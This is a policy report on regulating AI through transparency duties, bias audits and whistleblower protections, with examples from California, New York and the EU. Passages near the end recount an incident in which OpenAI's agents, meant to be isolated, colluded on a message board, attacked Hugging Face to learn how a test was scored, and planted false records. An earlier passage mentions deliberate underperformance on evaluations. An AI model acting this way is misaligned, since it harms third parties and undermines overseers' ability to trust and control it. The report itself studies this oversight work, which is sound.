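Developers know much more when they run the product themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. OpenAI served those users directly, so it could count them and change how the model replied. SB 53 doesn't require a company to make or publish such an estimate. A legislature could therefore get much of the missing information about chatbots from developers alone, but it could not do so for hiring or welfare software.

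### What developer duties can still do

Good documentation helps deployers test their own systems. An employer that wants to check a tool for bias needs to know which model it contains, what the developer has tested and when the model changes. A bias test is valid only for the version tested, so an unannounced update can invalidate an earlier result. All 13 companies in the index published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, while SB 53 has no comparable duty to inform customers.

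Regulators can also use a company's published statements against it, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrow. It covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that falsely advertised its model as free of racial bias would not break this rule.

A false claim about bias or child safety might break general consumer law, which covers claims on any subject. The California Attorney General is already using that law against OpenAI over what the company told the public about its safeguards. The same theory would work for bias or child safety, provided the company had made a claim about them. Requiring companies to publish would therefore help even if the legislature created no new offence, because they would have to make claims that officials could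 check.

Some companies already publish evaluations that the law doesn't require. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, was 69% less common among free users than with the previous model and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI later added results on conversations about mental health. Wan and colleagues highlight this as a subject on which OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic.

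Both companies also reported results in 2025 on BBQ, a widely used bias test. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi with an app and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. The results are useful for judging a chatbot but are weak evidence about hiring, because a model can answer such questions correctly by declining to choose, while a tool that ranks CVs has to put someone first.

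SB 53 encourages developers to go beyond its minimum but doesn't require it. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, since Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks may lead to liability and lawsuits. A duty on all large developers to publish evaluations for named harms, such as bias and child safety, would remove most of that disadvantage. The duty should require the same evaluation method from one release to the next, or each company will choose the test on which its new model looks best.

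### How much companies disclose about use

System cards have become long, but their length is a poor guide to what they cover. Free Systems' *Model Cards* summarises 28 of them, dated April 2025 to September 2026, as trading cards, and lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Its summary of that model begins with scores for mathematics and unfamiliar games. Readers would have to look elsewhere to find out which employers or agencies use the model.

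The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a more systematic measure. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each listed item of information the company discloses about its flagship model. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition scored 41 on average. Two of the index's categories directly concern deployment. "Usage data" covers how much people use the model, where and for what. "Impact" covers the products built on the model, how many people use them, and the largest business and government customers.

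| Company (Wan and colleagues) | Total out of 100 | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 86% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 20% | 14% |
| Meta | 31 | 0% | 14% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 25% | 29% |

Thirteen companies that train some of the most capable models disclosed little about where those models end up. Anthropic did best at disclosing usage, partly because it had analysed a million consumer conversations and published the results. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time.

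Even a perfect score on the index would not reveal much harm. A company can earn the point for some items by stating that it lacks the information and naming who holds it, so Writer can score 100% on usage data while saying that its customers don't tell it enough. The impact category has an item for assessing the model's benefits but none for harm to the people on whom deployers use it. The item on the five largest government contracts would be more useful to a legislature, because a journalist could take that list to the agencies.

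The average score fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had published before, but the researchers also changed the test. Of its 100 items, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same and several became stricter. A better sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The scores also predate SB 53 and the enforcement of Europe's model rules, so they show how companies behaved when disclosure was mostly voluntary.

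### Duties that show where systems are in use

The EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. A system card does not contain these facts. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not private employers that use AI to rank job applicants.

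Deployers send the results of their impact assessments to the market surveillance authority. The public will see less, in an EU database where vendors must register their high-risk systems. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems and include a summary of the impact assessment, but entries on policing and migration go into a closed section. Private employers don't have to register. Canada is more open about its federal agencies' systems. The agencies must answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system and publish the results, and systems that score higher need stricter safeguards.

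The European duties depend on the high-risk rules, which for listed uses now start in December 2027. Some governments already run algorithm registers, which are public lists of the software that agencies use, and their experience suggests that many agencies will not register their systems unless someone makes them. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 central government bodies and found only about 5% of them in the voluntary national register. Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 it held only 33 entries, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

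A low count may mean that agencies use little AI or that they haven't registered it, and an outsider can't tell which. The Dutch auditors could tell because they asked the agencies directly. A drafter could make the duty harder to ignore by forbidding agencies to pay a vendor for a system until the system has a register number. This would still miss software that staff write themselves or use for free.

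Notices reach the person affected, unlike a register. Deployers in the EU will have to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and those people will often be able to ask for an explanation of its role. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of a woman in Austria after a phone company refused her a contract because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that people must receive an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. An employer can avoid this GDPR duty by having a recruiter make a genuine final decision.

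New York City provides the best-known evidence on notices to job applicants. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to tell candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, and to publish a summary of a bias audit. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 students check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. A state comptroller's audit later found that the city agency enforcing the law had received two complaints about such tools in two years. With so few notices, the number of complaints is a bad measure of compliance.

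The Digital Services Act lets researchers study patterns that no single user could see. Researchers approved by a national authority can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to investigate systemic risks, including discrimination. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, and other provisions already covered access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The AI Act has no equivalent for hiring software, although outside researchers have the same difficulty seeing the whole pattern there.

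### One rejected application

Suppose a woman returns to work after four years caring for her children and applies for a job at a private logistics company. The company's recruiting software, which a vendor built on a frontier model, ranks 900 CVs, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The woman comes 212th and receives a standard rejection. The table shows what three people could learn under each set of duties if everyone complies.

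| Duties | The applicant | A journalist | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing about the application. If she learns which model it was, she can read its intended uses and contact the developer | The same public documents | The same documents, plus confidential summaries of catastrophic risk |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | That a high-risk system took part, and on request its role and the main reasons for the decision | That the vendor sells such a product, but not that this company uses it | The vendor's technical documentation and the system's logs |
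| New York City's Local Law 144 | Advance notice, with the qualities the tool assesses | A summary of the bias audit on the employer's website | Whatever it obtains by investigating a complaint |
| Algorithm register for public bodies | Nothing, because the employer is private | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing about the ranking | Nothing about the ranking. If the job was advertised on a large platform, the public advertising archive | The platform's data on who saw the advertisement |

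The frontier laws do least for her, although the company's software runs on a frontier model. Only the EU's high-risk rules would give her both a notice and an explanation. Even then, she would not learn whether the tool marks down other people with career breaks, because she would see only the decision about her. The regulator could look for a pattern in the system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months where they control them, but the logs may not record who took a career break or whom the recruiter eventually interviewed. The regulator could make that comparison if deployers had to keep the CVs, rankings and outcomes together for a fixed period. Data-protection law would require limits on how long the company kept them and who could read them.

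The duties also aren't linked to each other. The applicant's notice doesn't have to name the underlying model, so she may be unable to find the developer's published restrictions, and the developer may never learn that its model is ranking CVs. A legislature could require every notice to include the product's registration number, and every registration to name the model and version inside the product. If the developer's terms prohibited hiring decisions, the applicant could find this out by looking up the number in her rejection letter. The developer, the regulator and the journalist could all use the same number. The extra cost would be small because the vendor already knows which model it bought.

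## Ordering outside audits

The rejected applicant could see only her own result. An auditor with the company's records could compare all 900 CVs and check whether the software marks down people with career breaks. In the 2024 survey described earlier, experts rated outside audits highly for both bias and weapons risks. But lawmakers use the word "audit" for very different examinations, and an auditor equipped for one often can't do another.

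### What auditors examine

| Subject of the audit | Access and data | Skills | Possible second purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's dangerous capabilities | The model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, and its written reasoning | Machine learning, plus biology or computer security | Testing the same model for biased answers or encouragement of self-harm |
| A company's compliance with its own safety plan | Internal records, staff interviews, logs of how the company uses its models | Investigation and security engineering | Checking how the company protects users' data and handles complaints, if the plan covers them |
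| A deployed system's outcomes by group | Each person's result, with race, sex and other characteristics, and the deployer's cut-off | Statistics and discrimination law | Very little for catastrophic risk |
| A platform's risk management | Risk assessments, internal tests, data on what users see | Auditing, law and data science | Covering discrimination and public security together, where the law lists both |

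Testing for dangerous capabilities is hard even with good access, because a model may underperform on purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, faced this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. It had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to answer what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, so its conclusion depended partly on what the company told it.

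An auditor of hiring outcomes needs to know who applied, whom the employer selected and which groups the applicants belonged to, but doesn't need to see inside the model. Even months of testing GPT-5 would not show an evaluator whom a logistics company interviewed.

A single audit could most easily serve both agendas where the developer also runs the product, as with consumer chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the main proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, already has a fairly wide scope. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Errors that injure users and theft of their data would also count. Discrimination isn't among the examples, though biased answers might fit under unintended behaviour. An auditor who already has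 secure access to a chatbot could add tests for bias at modest cost, but those tests would reveal little about the employers who build hiring products on the same model.

### New York City's bias audits

Most of the evidence on mandatory audits of algorithms comes from New York City's Local Law 144. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

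The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. Suppose 700 people apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |

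All three ratios pass the four-fifths (0.8) rule of thumb. The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though general discrimination law would still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor counts the share of each group above the median score. In the earlier example, men's scores averaged 60 and women's 57, with a standard deviation of 10. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the median is 58.5. About 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above it, so the published ratio is 0.79. An employer that interviews only people who score above 75 has a ratio of 0.54, which wouldn't appear in the audit.

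Another problem is that the auditor has to leave applicants who don't state their race or sex out of the ratios and only report how many there were. Suppose 100 more people applied for the job in the table without stating their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 300, or 17%, and their impact ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected all 100 instead, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, 50%, and the white applicants' impact ratio would fall to 0.60.

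In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing people belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 29 of the 100 in the example would be in the Black group, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.73, still below 0.8.

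### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, students searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer and didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

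Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law covers hiring software if its score gets 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test get 30% each, but not if all three get equal weight.

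In the reports that students did find, only nine of the 386 impact ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (The study's text puts the rest at 96%, but its counts give almost 98%.) However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

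Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of 2.3% is a share of ratios, not audits, so the two findings may be consistent. The earlier study's reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

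The contents of the audits were often poor. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats anyone. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit containing little or nothing from its own recruitment. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. One auditor passed tools even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

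The law did lead to published figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But neither study could establish whether discrimination had fallen, because most employers published nothing and the law required no earlier measurements for comparison.

### How the city enforced the law

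In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

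Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the same numbers and say that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

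The department also made it hard to complain. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when it reviewed the 32 audits.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence given how few applicants know enough to complain. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

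Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, predicts that the department will become more aggressive under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission and now has more money and staff. But the department will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and its other work on consumers and employees.

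### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Commission designates the large online platforms covered by the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, so companies can't exempt themselves from its audit duty. They must pay for an independent audit every year. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that they must also act on the auditor's recommendations if the result isn't fully positive. Platforms must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and publish the reports, though they may remove confidential information.

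An auditor can check some requirements by opening the app, such as the rule that a platform must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Deciding whether the platform has been diligent in assessing risks to fundamental rights takes judgement. If its algorithm shows engineering jobs mostly to men, an auditor should ask whether the company looked for that risk and what it did about it. This test is less direct than New York's impact ratio, but it can cover harms that nobody has reduced to a formula.

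The first reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined first-round audits of Facebook and Instagram by EY and of TikTok by KPMG. EY also audited Google Search and Pinterest, and *Doing Audits Right* (2025) cites those reports. Large accounting firms are an understandable choice for a new duty because they know how to examine a company's internal controls, but they may have less experience testing a recommendation algorithm for discrimination.

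The Commission's main cases didn't depend on these audits. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in April, months before the first reports were public. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both companies had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Audits may have supplied useful evidence or led platforms to fix problems quietly, but the public record doesn't show that they have made platforms safer.

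### What frontier laws ask for

California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from the RAISE Act before it reached its final form. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, might stop a state from adding such a requirement later.

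The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release. But a developer may decide that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, so these evaluators may never test for it.

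Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make decisions about safety. They propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only level 1, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors would have more access to confidential information and rely less on companies' statements.

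They also want auditors to state when their findings stop being valid, because a model can change within days of a report. That would also help with hiring tools, since an unannounced update can invalidate a bias audit that the law accepts for a year. Some of the proposal's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, though contributors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation.

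### METR's investigation of OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the conditions they worked under, which makes it a useful case for judging what a frontier AI audit can achieve.

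The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These 700 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. People outside the company would have found all this very difficult to establish.

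OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript containing each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A company that wanted to hide something might have refused to provide more, so a law on audits should entitle auditors to ask for more data and to test whether it is complete.

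The investigation was limited to seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to, about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, how far the attackers had got, whether the planned fixes would work or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and they did not investigate that either. OpenAI's own report covered events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

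These limits matter for both agendas. Someone worried about loss of control would want to know whether the safeguards now work, and a Hugging Face customer would want to know whether the agents had taken their data, which was part of the excluded question about the extent of the compromise.

The investigation also had technical limits. The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had planted as tests. Those METR found were all small and obvious, but an auditor of frontier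 models can't assume that the evidence is intact.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that a report made on such terms can't be called independent and that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The investigation was much better than having only OpenAI's account, but the commenter is right about the incentive, because an investigator who needs the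 next invitation has a reason to be tactful.

### Who chooses the auditor

| Audit | Who decides that it applies | Who chooses the auditor and pays | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer, though a vendor often arranges it | Whatever data the employer or vendor supplies |
| Digital Services Act | The European Commission | The platform | Relevant data and premises, as of right |
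| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which may claim an exception | The developer | The model, with the access the developer arranges |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI invited METR, which took no fee | What OpenAI agreed to share |

In all four cases, the organisation being examined chooses its examiner, and New York's market for bias audits is small enough for this to matter. Gerchick and colleagues found that three firms had produced more than half the reports. An auditor known for unfavourable findings may lose customers to its competitors.

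The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits. *Null Compliance* cites research in which auditors fabricated air-quality readings. In one of these studies, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories that were required to have environmental audits. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, auditors were assigned to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging a company's safety culture is harder than measuring smoke, but an impact ratio is about as easy to recheck as a smoke reading.

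Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also see an urgent need for other ways of paying auditors, but leave these to be worked out. The Digital Services Act already bars auditors from selling a platform other related services in the year before or after an audit, and from working for fees that depend on the result. Neither the recommendations nor the Act would stop a company from choosing the most lenient of several independent firms. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can instead appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

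The lack of agreed standards makes lenient auditing hard to detect. New York's rules specify the formula for the impact ratio, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. By definition an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors had used a different comparison group from the one the formula requires. They want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a public archive and to keep old audits online.

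For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron scandal. It could also accredit bias auditors, since independence and record-keeping matter in both fields, but it would need separate examinations because the two kinds of audit require different skills. Legislatures could start with the parts that are easy to check, such as ratios and the completeness of records, and leave broader judgements about a company's safety for later, since waiting for perfect standards would postpone audits indefinitely.

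It is easier to tell who is covered by a frontier law than by a hiring law, because outsiders can at least estimate a model's training compute, whereas only the employer knows how much weight a recruiter gave to a ranking. A hiring law could solve this by covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, unless the employer files a signed statement explaining why its tool doesn't count. An employer without an audit would then either have a statement on file, which an inspector could check, or be breaking the law. Vendors should also have to give auditors access to the data and the model, because New York's law puts all its duties on employers, who often can't see either.

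Even a good audit changes little if no one has to act on its findings. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to respond to an impact ratio of 0.5. A legislature could require the employer to stop using the tool until the employer has corrected the disparity or shown that the selection method is necessary for the job, which is close to what American discrimination law already expects of employers in court. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to delay release or halt internal use until the developer has dealt with the evaluators' findings.

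## Protecting people who report problems

An auditor can examine only the records that a company supplies or that the auditor knows to ask for. Employees often know which other records matter. They may know, for example, that a hiring tool failed one bias test before the company published the result of another. Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on such knowledge, mainly by forbidding their employers to punish them for it. Whoever drafts such a law has to decide whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can win if the employer retaliates. A narrow rule on one of these points can undo generous rules on the others. For example, someone who reports a covered problem to the wrong recipient may have no protection.

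These choices are awkward in AI because much of what worries staff is legal. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of law-breaking, and the signatories complained that the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left, although refusing could have cost him nearly $2 million in vested equity. The company backed down after press coverage.

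### Who may report what under SB 53

California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, when SB 53 gave frontier developers new duties. The statute protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a law has been broken and tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also covers reports that a developer has breached its SB 53 duties. As LawAI explains, any employee can report that a company has ignored its own safety framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident.

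Fortune (2026) described an allegation of this kind in February. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. An employee who reported the same thing to the attorney general would not have to prove it, only to have reasonable cause to believe it.

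SB 53 gives a further right to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI thinks courts may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading would include most information-security staff, because they protect the model's weights from theft, while a narrow reading would include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk. Employees covered only by the broad reading have to decide whether to report without knowing if they have this right.

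Contractors have neither form of protection, unless a court decides that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee. Earlier drafts of the bill protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators removed these groups in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies were worried about their trade secrets and that protecting too many people would increase the number who used the law unfairly.

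That worry is a better reason to restrict who may receive reports than to exclude contractors from protection. A contractor who informs the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does the same. Contractors also often do the relevant work, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### Forty-nine deaths

The right to report dangers that break no law depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI points out that a safety engineer who expected a failure to kill 49 people would apparently have no right to report it to the government. The group also objects that the harm must come from a single incident, which could exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives through different failures at different times. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person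 directs, whatever their scale, because it counts only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The threshold applies to the size of the disaster, and the probability need only be "foreseeable and material". A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths may therefore qualify, but a near-certainty of 40 deaths can't. This makes some sense in a statute about catastrophes, but it is much harder to defend as a test of whether an employee can be fired for reporting a problem, because the employee has to estimate the death toll of an event that has never happened.

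A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt and needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so an honest and sensible mistake doesn't forfeit protection. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that employees are mostly unprotected until harm has occurred. It quotes a privacy campaigner who thinks they would need "a crystal ball", but the injury requirements are part of the definition of critical safety incidents, which companies must report.

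The wording leaves another gap because the danger must be to "public health or safety", while a catastrophic risk can consist of property damage alone. A covered employee who believed that a company's AI agents could steal $2 billion from banks would have found a catastrophic risk, but a court might not accept that it endangered public health or safety. The employee would then have to find a breach of law to report.

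### Where reports go and what employees can win

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosure to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", according to both LawAI and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

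Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They have to update the person who made a report every month, and show reports and responses every quarter to officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify who made a report.

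The rules of proof are much more favorable to the employee. An employee has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, the company loses, although it would win under the ordinary civil standard. The employee can also ask for a temporary court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up, and an order, if granted, stays in force during an appeal.

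Fines are the weakest part of these protections. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose at most $10,000 for a violation, and the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in that much revenue in under 11 minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, since the company may have to pay damages and legal fees. Luskin complains that SB 53, unlike most whistleblower laws, doesn't spell out back pay or compensation, but notes that Californians can also sue under common law when a dismissal violates public policy.

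A report may also prompt no action. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that SB 53 doesn't require the company itself to report such a danger. The Act in effect leaves reporting it to a group of employees whose membership is uncertain. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of their reports, which will at least show whether anyone uses the right to report.

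### Whether discrimination is unprotected

SB 53's special whistleblower right doesn't cover discrimination, surveillance or wrongful denial of benefits. People who report these harms are still protected in many cases, because the harms are already illegal.

Suppose an engineer at a small Californian vendor discovers that its hiring software marks down applicants with career breaks, most of them mothers. California's employment law forbids selection methods that disproportionately exclude women unless the employer has a business justification, and regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that this applies to automated tools. The engineer can report the software to the state's Civil Rights Department or a superior, and section 1102.5 forbids the vendor to retaliate. This protection does not depend on the size of the model or the number of applicants affected, whereas a safety engineer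 at a frontier AI developer who reports a danger that breaks no law has to meet a threshold of 50 victims.

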